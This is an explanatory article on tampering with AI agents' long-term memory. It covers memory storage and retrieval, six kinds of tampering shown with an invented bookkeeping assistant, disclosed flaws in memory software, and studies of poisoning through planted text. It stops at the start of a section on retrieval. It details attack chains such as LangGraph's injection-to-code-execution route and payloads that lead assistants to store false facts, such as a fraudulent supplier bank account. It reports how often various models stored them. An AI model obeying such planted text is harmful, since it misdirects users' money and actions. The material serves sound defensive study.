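# Tampering with an AI system's long-term memory, and how to detect it

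## How an AI system stores memories and reads them back

The long-term memory of an AI assistant or agent is the set of records that the system keeps outside its model and reads back in later sessions. For example, if a user mentions that she is vegetarian, the assistant can plan a dinner without meat weeks later, in a new conversation. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have memory features, and so do many agents, which are assistants that also act through tools such as email, code or payments. Someone tampers with this memory when they insert, change, delete, roll back, fake or withhold records against the system's rules. A false record can keep affecting the system's behaviour as long as it remains, even in sessions where the attacker has no part.

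The memory store is the database, index or folder that holds the records. The memory software is the code that writes, searches and loads those records.

### Where an AI system can hold information

*AI Meets Brain* (2025), a survey comparing AI and human memory, sorts AI memory into three types. The first is stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which ordinary conversation does not change. The second is the context window, the text available to the model in the current session, including its instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user attached. The third is external storage, which a bigger context window does not replace. As *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a bigger window lets the model work with more text at once, but it does not store anything across sessions or provide a way to delete months of history or control access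 to it.

External records take several forms, and one product may use more than one. Mem0, a memory layer between an application and its model, keeps facts and their metadata as rows in an SQL database and numerical representations of the same facts in a vector database. It can also keep a separate record of people, places and projects and the links between them. The agent OpenClaw uses plain Markdown files that anyone with access to the folder can read. Another form is saved task state. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, has "checkpointers" that save the state of one thread of work so that it can resume after an interruption, and separate "stores" that hold preferences and facts across threads.

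The same information is often stored in several of these places at once. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users who want something forgotten to check the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. It also warns that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

The distinction between model and records isn't entirely clear either. *Learning to Remember* (2026), another survey, groups the model's internal caches and add-on modules with its weights, but some systems save such caches and reload them later. People can't check a saved cache by reading it, as they can with a text file.

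Agent memory is content that a later session will read, whereas RAM is the fast working storage in which a running program holds its data. The classic attack on RAM is the buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the space it set aside and overwrites whatever lies next to it. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Cisco security researcher Idan Habler contrasts this with agent memory, where the concern is that an attacker alters what the model later treats as legitimate context. A weakness in memory software can therefore be as simple as a missing permission check, and real memory software has had such flaws. Some agent memory is itself held in RAM, such as the saved states of LangGraph's simplest checkpointers, which a restart wipes.

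### Writing, storing, retrieving and using a record

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life of a memory into six phases: write, store, retrieve, execute, share and propagate, and finally forget and roll back. The first four make up the basic cycle. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, put that cycle into two equations. One covers the session in which a memory forms:

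M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

Here U is the user's input, which consists of a query q and any attached material d, such as a document or a web page. M is the memory bank before the session and M′ the bank after it. W is the writing mechanism. The sign ∪ stands for union, so M′ contains everything in M together with whatever W adds. The other equation covers a later session:

y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new input. R is the retrieval step, which picks the records in M′ that seem relevant to U′. G is the language model, which generates the response y. The model gets only the records R picks from M′, and it no longer has the original input U to compare them with.

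AI systems save memories in one of two ways. In some, such as ChatGPT, the model decides to save something and calls a memory tool. In others, a separate memory manager monitors the conversation and decides what to keep. Mem0 works the second way. When new messages arrive, it looks up related stored memories, uses a language model to extract lasting facts from the messages, removes duplicates, and computes the representations needed for search. By default, it keeps the extracted facts and discards the original wording, so "I prefer aisle seats" becomes "User prefers aisle seats". Because the record is a model's paraphrase, no one can confirm its accuracy from the record alone.

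The union in the first equation describes a memory that only grows. Mem0's automatic path currently works this way. If a user moves from Austin to Seattle, the software stores the new city beside the old one and relies on retrieval to rank the current fact first. According to Mem0's upgrade guide, an earlier version used a second model call to choose between adding, updating and deleting. Applications can still request updates and deletions explicitly. Other products routinely revise their records. OpenClaw marks an outdated preference as superseded in place. ChatGPT's memory began in 2024 as a list of saved notes, and OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the background process that now synthesises and rewrites it, turning "You're going to Singapore in July" into "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. A fuller version of the first equation would be M′ = (M − D) ∪ A, where D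 is the set of records the system removes or replaces and A is the set it adds.

Replacing a record erases its old value. *LEDGER* (2026), a study of agent memory under changing facts, tested several systems on 93 questions about earlier dates. Mem0, in a configuration that overwrote memories in place, answered 27 correctly and in another 27 answers gave a later value for the earlier date. LEDGER's own system answered 69 correctly, and replaying the full transcript produced 74 correct answers. The systems also differ in how they extract and search memories, so overwriting does not explain the whole gap. An investigator faces the same loss when trying to find out what a record held before someone altered it.

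AI systems read memories back in different ways. OpenClaw loads two of its files, one about the user and one of lasting facts, at the start of every session, and searches most older notes only when needed. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude sends requests to view, create, edit, delete or rename files in a memory directory. The developer's application carries out each request and returns text, which is the model's only view of the files.

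### Search by embedding

Much memory software searches by meaning. A separate model turns each record into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector) computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The query gets a vector too. In the standard design, which *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) summarises, the software then scores each record by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

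Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software returns the k records with the highest scores, where k is a small number that the developer chooses.

Search by meaning misses some relevant records even when nobody has tampered with the memory. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of dimensions in the vectors limits which sets of k documents any query can return. The best embedding models tested in the paper also failed on a test made of very simple queries. Many products therefore combine search by meaning with keyword matching. In Mem0's open-source version, keyword matches can move a record up the ranking but cannot add one that the search by meaning did not find.

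### Eight records

Take an invented bookkeeping assistant for a small joinery firm. It reads invoices and email, prepares payments, and keeps eight records in its memory store:

1. The firm's financial year ends on 31 March.
2. Any payment above £2,000 needs the owner's approval.
3. The owner wants a list of unpaid bills every Monday morning.
4. Harlow Timber supplies the firm's oak and sends its invoice on the first of the month.
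5. Harlow Timber's bank account for payments ends in 4417.
6. The firm pays its suppliers 30 days after the invoice date.
7. Fuel receipts go under "site visits", not "general expenses".
8. Last year's tax return was late because two receipts were missing; check receipts before filing.

When the owner asks the assistant to pay Harlow's latest invoice, for £3,100, the system should retrieve record 5, which lists the account to pay, and record 2, which requires approval for the payment. Record 2 doesn't include Harlow's name, so a search by meaning could well rank it below record 4, which does. Until Harlow changed banks in June, record 5 listed an account ending in 2093.

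### Six kinds of tampering

Suppose an attacker wants the £3,100, or merely wants the payment to go wrong, and controls an account ending in 8802.

| Kind | What the attacker does | What the store then holds | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting | Adds a ninth record: Harlow now uses the account ending in 8802 | The original eight and a false one | Two conflicting accounts, or only the false one |
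| Changing | Replaces 4417 with 8802 in record 5 | Eight records, one of them false | The false account |
| Deleting | Removes record 2 | Seven true records | No approval rule |
| Restoring an old state | Puts back a copy of the store from May | Genuine records, out of date | The account ending in 2093 |
| Faking at reading | Replaces 4417 with 8802 in the text on its way to the model | All eight, correct | The false account |
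| Withholding at reading | Drops record 2 from the search results | All eight, correct | No approval rule |

Attackers often insert a false record through the system's ordinary writing process, which is usually called memory poisoning. In the notation above, the attacker gets W to produce the false record without touching the store directly. Changing, deleting and restoring alter M′ between sessions. The last two kinds of tampering alter the output of R.

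An old state of an agent's memory is hard to recognise because every record in it is exactly as an authorised writer left it. Security engineers call this property integrity, and it does not make a record true. The problem is that the state is out of date. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), a design for running agents on machines that the agents' owners do not fully trust, therefore requires an agent's store to have both integrity and freshness, which is assurance that the data are the latest version.

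An attacker who fakes or withholds records as they are read leaves the stored records intact. An accountant who opened the store the next morning would find eight correct records and no explanation for the payment. *MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026), a protocol for checking what a memory system returned, lists substitution, replay, and the omission or reordering of results among the attacks a verifier must catch. Omission is the hardest of these to distinguish from normal operation, because retrieval routinely leaves records out. A search that returns the top five of the eight records drops three. When OpenClaw's main memory file outgrows its allotted space, OpenClaw keeps the full file on disk and gives the model a truncated copy. So if the approval rule doesn't reach the model, the cause might be an attack, a poor ranking or a file that was too long.

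The table does not classify every case clearly. If a system keeps text and embeddings in separate databases, someone could alter record 2's vector but not its text, so that searches no longer find the record. This changes the store but has the same effect as withholding the record, and a check of the text alone would miss it.

### What the attacker can reach

An attacker with the least access can only supply text that the assistant will read. For the bookkeeping assistant, this could be a stranger who emails a forged invoice. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, assumes an attacker who can plant instructions in emails, web pages or documents, but cannot modify the agent's code, its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or its memory software, and cannot read or write the store. It also assumes that the attacker knows the system prompt and the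 type of memory in use, because an attacker could set up a copy of a public product and probe it. Pulipaka and colleagues assume an attacker with the same access who knows neither. Two success rates for "text-only" attackers may therefore rest on different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

An attacker can be an ordinary user who talks to the assistant directly. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes an attacker who has no special privileges or direct access to the store, but who can send as many queries as the rate limits allow. The victim is another user. Such an attacker threatens others mainly where users share records. If a firm's owner and two clerks use the same store, a clerk can falsely tell the assistant that Harlow has changed banks, and the owner's next payment to Harlow may go to the wrong account.

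Someone who calls the memory interface directly bypasses the conversation and doesn't have to persuade the model. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for such interfaces with five operations: remember, recall, forget, merge and expire. The format lets an application hold a new record until a person approves it, but approval is off by default. A caller who has an agent's identifier can also read everything that agent stored, which helps an attacker forge convincing records.

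An attacker who can edit the database file directly also bypasses the interface's checks and can do anything to the records, including replacing them with last month's copy. They may also be able to remove the evidence. In Munirathinam's own implementation, the log of operations is in the same file as the memories, and only the program's conventions keep it append-only, so anyone who can write to the file can delete log entries.

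A memory router may send each query to several stores and merge their answers, so an attacker who controls one store can return invented results without altering records in the others. Munirathinam tested this on 50 synthetic memories with an attacker who knew how many results the router would fetch and filled every top place. When the router ranked results by the highest raw score, the share of correct records in the top five fell from 100% to 50%. It stayed at 100% when the router ignored raw scores and ranked each item by the sum of 1/(60 + rank) across the stores. With ranks counted from zero, one corrupt store can add at most 1/60, or about 0.017, to an item's total, whereas an item near the top of two uncorrupted stores' lists gets about 0.033. The protection weakens if the attacker can guess the identifier of a record that the uncorrupted stores also return, because the corrupt store's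 score for that record is then added to theirs.

Whoever controls the host, the machine that runs the memory software and the application, can carry out all six kinds of tampering. They can edit the store, restore an earlier copy of it, or rewrite text passing between the store and the model. They can also alter any check that runs on the same machine, so a useful check needs a reference held elsewhere, such as a key fingerprint that the owner obtained separately. Saidi concedes that an attacker who replaces both the evidence and every outside reference can present a different, internally consistent set of records.

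## Flaws in memory software that let an attacker write or fake records

An attacker who can only send text to an assistant has to get the AI to write the false record. But a flaw in the memory software may let someone without an account edit the store directly or insert a fake record into search results. Between October 2025 and August 2026, several such flaws became public in programs that developers use to give agents a memory. They fall into three classes that web developers have known about for decades: the program doesn't check who is making a request, it treats a user's input as part of a database query, or it runs code chosen by an attacker while loading stored data.

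Publicly disclosed flaws usually get a CVE number in a catalogue run by the US non-profit MITRE. Other databases copy its entries and sometimes add their own assessments. These databases include the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the open-source database OSV and the listings of Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

### Missing or bypassed authentication

A memory server accepts requests to add, search, change or delete records, and each type of request has its own address, or route. Before acting on a request, the server should check who sent it (authentication) and whether the sender is allowed to take that action on those records (authorisation). For example, a request to delete the joinery firm's approval rule should fail unless the sender has the owner's permissions.

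OpenMemory, a component of Mem0, made neither check. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-59705* (2026), its memory routes had no code to verify credentials. Anyone who could reach the server could name any user and then read, write or delete that user's memories. An attacker could therefore also restore an old state by copying the records and writing them back later. A single request could pause the service for every user. Mem0's developers published a patch, but the security vendor IONIX's page on the flaw, *CVE-2026-59705*, describes OpenMemory as a retired component that will get no further updates.

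Two entries from May 2026 describe the same omission in version 1.0.0 of the Mem0 server. OSV's *CVE-2026-31245* (2026) covers the route that creates memories, which a stranger could have used to tell the bookkeeping assistant that Harlow Timber had moved to the account ending in 8802. OSV's *CVE-2026-31241* (2026) covers the route that deletes memories. That route selected records by the user, agent or run they belonged to, so an attacker trying to delete the £2,000 rule might have had to erase the other seven records too, which the owner would be more likely to notice.

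The vector database Milvus checked credentials, but a flaw in its proxy, the component that receives requests, let outsiders bypass the check. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64513* (2025) describes the result as full administrative access, including the ability to read, modify or delete data. An attacker could therefore alter a record's vector to hide it from searches. Milvus fixed the proxy in versions 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5. Operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could instead remove one field from every incoming request, which suggests that the proxy had accepted a value the caller controlled as proof of identity.

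Those versions still had another flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-26190*, Milvus also served its whole data interface, without requiring credentials, on a network port meant for monitoring and management. Versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10 fixed this about three months after the proxy flaw became public. Until then, an operator who had installed 2.6.5 was still exposed if outsiders could reach the management port.

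The same inconsistency turned up in mcp-memory-service, a memory layer for AI applications that can work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Its document routes led to the same memories as its main memory routes but, unlike them, did not check credentials, even when the operator had set a key. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-50027* (2026), published in August, an outsider could use the document routes to upload content into the memory store, read stored documents, and permanently delete other people's memories.

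That product also had an authorisation flaw. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-49291* (2026), its MCP route checked only that a client had permission to read, but let the client store and delete memories as well. This would be like the joinery firm giving an outside auditor a login to view the assistant's memory, then finding that the login could also rewrite it. Version 10.65.3 corrected the permissions, but the document routes stayed open until version 10.67.1.

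MITRE's *CVE-2026-59726* (2026) describes a flaw in Ruflo, which coordinates coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Ruflo's default installation left the component through which agents call their tools open to the network without authentication. One of those tools runs operating-system commands. An attacker could use it to take over the container (the isolated environment in which the component runs), read the operator's keys for AI services, and plant false patterns in the store from which Ruflo's agents learn. SecurityWeek reported that planted patterns could alter the AI's output for all users.

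Noma Security, which found the flaw, told Ruflo's maintainers on 30 June 2026, and they released a fix within 24 hours. The fix doesn't undo an earlier intrusion. The company's *Noma Labs Discovers Critical Vulnerability* (2026) advises affected organisations to audit the AI's memory for tampering, replace their keys and rebuild their containers from a clean image. Noma has an interest in this advice because it sells products that detect memory tampering, but the reasoning is sound because updating the code leaves existing records unchanged. Cisco's Idan Habler described a similar danger to Help Net Security, citing MemoryTrap, a since-fixed method of compromising Claude Code's memory in which one poisoned memory object could spread across sessions, users and subagents.

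### Input that becomes part of a query

Programs send instructions to a database in a query language such as SQL. To find one user's records, a program has to combine a fixed instruction with a value that changes, such as the user's name. If the program pastes the value into the text of the query, a user can enter something that ends the value early and adds instructions of their own, which is called an injection attack. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the value separately, so the database never treats it as an instruction.

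LangGraph's checkpointers let an application search an agent's saved states by their metadata, for example for every state in which the field "user" equals "alice". The SQLite version passed the value "alice" as a parameter but pasted the field name directly into the query. An attacker who could choose the field name could therefore make the filter match, and so read, every saved state in the database (OSV, *GHSA-9rwj-6rc7-p77c*, 2025).

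In an advisory that OSV republishes, LangChain doubted that the flaw gave attackers much, arguing that people who can choose any field name probably already have legitimate access to the checkpoint database. That may be true of an internal debugging tool, but it is less plausible for a public application that shows each customer their own history. LangChain also conceded that the flaw could defeat filters an application relies on to keep users' data separate.

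INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025), published that October, describes an earlier injection flaw in the same package's SQLite store, which holds information across threads. Version 2.0.11 fixed that flaw, but OSV lists 2.0.11 among the versions with the vulnerable checkpointer. Yarden Porat, the researcher at the security company Check Point who reported the checkpointer flaw, also found less serious injection flaws. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026) gives examples involving settings, such as the maximum number of results, that LangGraph's code labelled as whole numbers and pasted into queries. Python doesn't enforce such labels, so a caller could supply text instead.

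LangGraph's Redis checkpointer had a similar flaw. Certain characters have special meanings in Redis's search language, and the checkpointer inserted users' filters into searches without neutralising those characters. NVD's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) describes the result as a bypass of intended access controls. On its own, this is a privacy breach. It becomes tampering if the application passes the results to an agent, which could then use someone else's genuine records or miss records that the altered search left out.

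Graphiti, a framework that stores an agent's knowledge as a graph of entities and the links between them, had an injection flaw that also let attackers write records. Searches in Graphiti can ask for entities with certain labels, and versions before 0.28.2 pasted those labels into queries in the graph language Cypher. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2504* (2026), an attacker could read data outside the intended search, modify or delete data, and cross the boundaries between different groups' records. In the bookkeeping assistant's memory, an attacker could insert a false account for Harlow, change the true one and delete the approval rule. The attacker could do only what Graphiti's own database account had permission to do.

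The attacker didn't need access to Graphiti. A model can call Graphiti's search tool through MCP and choose the labels itself. If that model read a malicious email or web page, instructions in the text could get it to search with a label the attacker had designed. This might give someone who can only supply text the same powers as someone who queries the database directly.

The label flaw affected only some of the databases that Graphiti works with. MITRE's *CVE-2026-32247* (2026) lists Neo4j, FalkorDB and Neptune as affected and Kuzu as unaffected, because Graphiti's code for Kuzu passed labels as parameters. Whether the same input worked as an attack therefore depended on how Graphiti built the query.

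### Stored data that runs code when loaded

A program saves an object, such as a message with its sender and time, to a database by converting it to a string of bytes. It later rebuilds the object from those bytes. This rebuilding step, called deserialisation, should produce only the kinds of object that the program expects.

LangGraph's loader for msgpack, a compact binary format, let the stored bytes name a function and an input, then called that function with that input. Its developers allowed this so that the loader could restore custom Python objects. Anyone who could write those bytes could therefore choose code for the server to run.

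LangChain classed this as a "post-exploitation" issue. Its advisory, republished as GCVE's *GHSA-G48C-2WQR-H844* (2026), assumes an attacker who can already write to the stored checkpoints, for example with stolen database credentials. Such an attacker could tamper with the agent's memory without this flaw, but the loader also gave them a way from the database into the running application, where they might find passwords and cloud credentials. LangChain knew of no practical way to exploit the flaw in existing deployments.

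Porat's attack removed the need for write access. It joined the unsafe loader to the injection flaw in the SQLite checkpointer, as follows:

1. An application lets users look up an agent's earlier states, and passes their filter to LangGraph unchecked.
2. The attacker submits a filter with a fragment of a query hidden in the name of a field. The fragment instructs the database to add one more row to the results, with contents that the attacker has supplied.
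3. The database returns that row along with any genuine ones. It has the same columns as a real checkpoint, and LangGraph handles it in the same way.
4. LangGraph loads the saved state in the row.
5. The bytes of that state name a function, the loader calls it, and the attacker can now run commands on the server.

Until the last step, the attacker has written nothing to the database. The fake record exists only in the result of one query, so an investigator who read every checkpoint on disk would find no trace of it. Any surviving evidence would be in the request and query logs. Software that verified each record when reading it might catch the fake.

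This is the clearest real example of faking at reading. Unlike in the case of Harlow's altered bank account, the harm came from loading the fake record, which didn't have to reach the model or mislead it. A history lookup normally returns its results to the person who asked for them, here the attacker, so a record that merely contained a lie might have deceived nobody. Once the attacker could run commands on the server, all six kinds of tampering became possible, including lasting changes to the store and to the program itself.

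Porat reports that LangGraph is downloaded more than 50 million times a month, but only some installations were open to this attack. The operator had to host LangGraph themselves, use the SQLite checkpointer, and let users control the filter on a history lookup. LangChain's hosted service, LangSmith Deployment, was not affected because it uses PostgreSQL and doesn't let customers substitute their own checkpointer. The Hacker News quotes Check Point as saying that self-hosted systems with the Redis checkpointer were exploitable too, but Porat's published steps show the route to code execution only for SQLite.

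Porat disclosed all three LangGraph flaws to LangChain on 19 November 2025. LangChain released the SQLite repair on 10 December, which was enough to break the attack chain. It released the Redis repair on 20 February 2026 and the change to the loader on 5 March. Check Point published the full chain on 11 June, six months after the first repair. From then on, attackers could read how to take over any system whose operator had not installed the December update.

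### What severity scores measure

Most of these flaws have a score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes whether it knows of anyone exploiting them. The table gives both for six of the flaws.

| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 score | Exploitation known to CISA | Date of CISA's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, SQLite injection | 7.3 | None | 11 December 2025 |
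| LangGraph, unsafe loading | 6.8 | None | 6 March 2026 |
| Graphiti, label injection | 8.1 | None | 13 March 2026 |
| Mem0's OpenMemory, no authentication | 9.8 | Proof of concept | 8 July 2026 |
| Ruflo, no authentication | 10.0 | None | 9 July 2026 |
| mcp-memory-service, open document routes | 9.8 | None | 17 August 2026 |

A proof of concept shows that an attack works without attacking a victim. CISA's entries also reflect only what it had assessed at the time. It assessed Ruflo as "none", although Noma had already given the maintainers a working demonstration, which it announced publicly three weeks later. In November 2026, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) described memory poisoning in general as a threat that researchers had mostly demonstrated and that attackers had not yet broadly used. A fake record that leaves nothing on disk is hard to discover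 afterwards, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it would be for an attack that leaves obvious traces.

The scores themselves depend heavily on judgement. For a flaw whose effects stay within the vulnerable component, version 3.1 of CVSS uses this formula and rounds the result up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10:

score = 8.22 × E + 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

E measures how easy the attack is. C, I and A measure the damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for none, 0.22 for low or 0.56 for high. All three Mem0 flaws let anyone on the network attack without an account, so each has an E of about 0.473 and a first term of about 3.89. OpenMemory's flaw counts as high on all three kinds of damage, which adds 5.87 and gives a score of 9.8. The flaw in Mem0's creation route counts as low on integrity and none on the other two, which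 adds 1.41 and gives a score of 5.3.

The flaw in the creation route would have scored 7.5 if the scorer had rated the damage to integrity as high. A low rating makes sense if an extra database row is only a nuisance, but one false record with a bank account number could be enough to make an assistant that pays invoices send money to a thief. The flaw in the deletion route scored 6.5, with low ratings for damage to both integrity and availability.

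Scorers also disagree about the same flaw. GitHub scored the SQLite injection 7.3, with a low effect on integrity, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025). NVD scored it 7.8, with a high effect on integrity, according to a copy of its data in cve.yack.one's *CVE-2025-67644*. "Integrity" is an awkward category for this flaw because the attacker can falsify what the program reads without altering anything in storage. OSV's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) lists the Redis injection at 6.5, with a high effect on confidentiality and none on integrity. CVSS scores each flaw separately, so these scores don't reflect the chain, in which two flaws rated 7.3 and 6.8 together gave an attacker control of a server.

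A CVSS score also doesn't estimate how likely an attack is. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System forecasts the chance that someone will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2025-67644* lists that chance as 2.1% for the SQLite injection, which is low but higher than the forecast for about four-fifths of all rated flaws. Neither measure covers how many installations meet the preconditions, how long a false record would stay in memory, or what the agent might do because of it.

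Official records can be out of date even on basic facts, such as whether a patch exists. According to the description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), no patch for LangGraph's loader is publicly known, but LangChain's advisory lists 1.0.10 as the fixed version. An operator who relied only on MITRE's record might have concluded that there was nothing to install.

### Standard repairs and their limits

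**Authentication on every route.** Milvus and mcp-memory-service both required authentication on one route but left another route to the same data open. A safer design refuses every request unless a developer has explicitly made an exception, so a forgotten route stays closed. Ruflo's maintainers moved toward this design. The repaired version starts locked down, and an operator who wants to expose it publicly has to choose that and require authentication. These checks don't help if credentials are stolen, if a valid login carries too many permissions, as the read-only clients of mcp-memory-service did, or if an authorised clerk lies to the assistant about Harlow's bank account.

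Parameterised queries prevent a value from being treated as an instruction, but many databases accept parameters only for values, not for structural parts of a query such as table names. Programs have to check those parts against a list or pattern of permitted names. Graphiti's repair consisted largely of such checks, which version 0.28.2 applies to labels in searches, labels in the queries that save data, and group identifiers.

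OSV's advisory on Graphiti also recommends giving the database account as few privileges as possible. If a search tool connects through a read-only account, a successful injection can't delete the approval rule. A read-only account would not have stopped the LangGraph chain, though, because the attacker only needed the database to answer a query, and the damage happened afterwards in the application.

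**Restricted loading.** LangGraph can now rebuild only objects whose types are on a safe list. The list includes dates, decimal numbers and some of LangGraph's own types, and LangGraph can automatically add types that an application declares. This strict mode is off by default, so unless an operator turns it on, the updated loader still rebuilds unlisted types and logs a warning. Even in strict mode, a custom loading function can bypass the list, and LangGraph may skip the restriction, with a warning, for checkpointers that don't support it.

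A restricted loader also doesn't check whether a record is true. The account number 8802 is ordinary text, which every loader has to accept. The restriction keeps a tampered record from taking over the server, but the record can still misdirect a payment.

Giving each user a separate database with its own credentials would protect records better than separating users or groups only in software, as OpenMemory and Graphiti did. OpenMemory relied on a user identifier that any caller could supply, and Graphiti relied on query conditions that an attacker could rewrite. With separate databases, an attacker who broke into one would reach only that user's records. This protection fails if the attacker becomes administrator of the whole database system, as the Milvus flaw allowed, or takes over a server that holds the credentials for every database.

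Separate stores also have drawbacks. The joinery firm's owner and two clerks share a store because they all need the same facts about suppliers. With three stores, someone would have to enter Harlow's new account three times, and a clerk with an outdated copy might pay the old account. Separate stores also wouldn't stop a stranger who emails the owner a forged invoice, because the assistant might save the false account number to the owner's store using valid credentials and a well-formed query.

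## How an attacker gets the AI to write the false memory itself

An attacker who finds no flaw in the memory software can still send the assistant something to read, such as a forged Harlow Timber invoice with the account ending in 8802. If the assistant saves that account as Harlow's, the access logs will show only an authorised write.

The attacker has to design both the false memory, here the account number, and the text that gets the assistant to store it. Pulipaka and colleagues call this text the payload. It may openly instruct the assistant to remember something, but if the assistant saves whatever looks useful, a plain statement may be enough.

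### Three stages, each of which can fail

The attack has to get through three stages:

1. Writing: the assistant stores the false memory in words that keep the attacker's meaning.
2. Retrieval: when the owner later asks to pay Harlow, the memory software puts the false record before the model.
3. Use: the model acts on the record instead of ignoring it or checking with the owner.

The chance that the whole attack works is the product of three rates:

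P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved | written) × P(used | written and retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that", so each later rate counts only the trials that passed the earlier stages. An attack with a 99% write rate can still fail most of the time if a later rate is low.

Researchers also use "attack success rate" to measure different stages of an attack. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, use it for the share of trials that leave the false record in the store. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* uses it for the share of trials in which the agent's final answer is wrong.

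### Writing

Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which agents write memories. Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases covering six kinds of attack. They ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES, both using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B model. The table gives an example of each attack on the bookkeeping assistant and the share of false memories that each tested agent stored.

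| Channel | Example attack | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by HERMES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | An invoice tells the assistant to remember Harlow's new account | 18.3% | 42.7% |
| Explicit instruction | The same, but the instruction takes effect when the user next agrees to something | 67.9% | 76.0% |
| Standing policy to save useful information | An invoice states the new account as a fact | 8.3% | 64.5% |
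| Standing policy to save useful information | An email describes an invented past payment that went well | 31.7% | 73.3% |
| Compaction, which condenses a long session into a summary | Several attachments repeat the new account | 45.1% | 85.2% |
| Turning a finished task into a reusable procedure | A task contains an extra step that skips the owner's approval | Not supported | 58.3% |

HERMES stored 66.7% on average and OpenClaw 34.3%. The gap was widest for false facts stated without any instruction. Dash and colleagues attribute this to HERMES's freer policy on what to save, and to its condensing its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit hostile text can easily reach. They conclude that agents that write and retrieve memories more eagerly are easier to poison. Both agents used the same model, so the model can't explain the gap, but the agents differ in several other ways, so the comparison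 doesn't isolate the effect of eagerness. For email, Slack and web pages, the researchers gave the agent the hostile text in a block labelled as untrusted. An agent fetching its own email might not get that label.

Some agents barely filter what they save. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to five memory agents, each running on four models. The agents stored about 98% of the false memories. A-Mem, Letta and MemoryOS stored every one, while Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform content before saving it, sometimes lost the false part. In one example, which resembles the Harlow fraud, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent later sends the colleague's mail to the attacker.

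Pulipaka and colleagues studied assistants in which a model decides what to save. They built 700 pairs, each with a document and a false memory to plant with it. The documents came from 15 sources, including news articles, legal filings, code and patents. In 500 pairs, the false memory concerned the assistant's behaviour, such as a brand the user supposedly prefers or a medical condition the user doesn't have. In the other 200, it concerned an agent's actions, such as where to upload files.

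The researchers searched for a payload by using one language model to propose templates and another to explain why templates had failed. They kept a template that worked across many documents and false memories, so an attacker wouldn't have to write a new one for each victim. They counted a write as a success only if a language model acting as judge found that the stored memory had the meaning the attacker intended.

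The researchers tested both a memory tool and a separate memory manager. The manager received only the user's question and the model's answer, so the false claim had to appear in the answer before the manager could save it. The table gives the write rates for both.

| Model | Behaviour, memory tool | Behaviour, separate manager | Actions, memory tool | Actions, separate manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
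| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The attacker needed more skill against some models than others. An older, cruder attack puts the false memory in a fake user review at the end of the document. In trials with a memory tool and behaviour goals, this attack never worked on Claude. It worked in under 5% of trials on the two GPT models, about 62% on Gemini and Kimi, and 79% on DeepSeek.

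Claude and GPT-5.4 also differed in what the user saw when an attack failed. In the behaviour tests, when Claude stored nothing, it openly refused in 42% of cases, often warning the user about the instruction in the document. GPT-5.4 openly refused in 3% of such cases and otherwise just answered the question. A user who received only the answer would be just as safe in that session, but wouldn't learn that the document was hostile.

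Write rates depend on the product as well as the model. GPT-5.5 stored nearly everything in an imitation of ChatGPT's set-up, but less in set-ups modelled on Claude's and Gemini's. The choice of manager mattered even more. When five managers processed the same conversations about 70 documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored 24.3% of the false memories and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stored 63.8%, the most of the five. The researchers used Flash-Lite for their main results, so the rates in the manager columns above are probably higher than is typical for this design.

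The set-ups were reconstructions based largely on system prompts that other people had extracted from the products, so Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live web products. ChatGPT stored the false memory in 24 cases, Claude in 24 and Kimi in 22. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the counts show that these attacks carry over to real products, but not how often a new attack would work. This is why Claude's 24 out of 25 doesn't contradict its low rates in the table.

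### Retrieval

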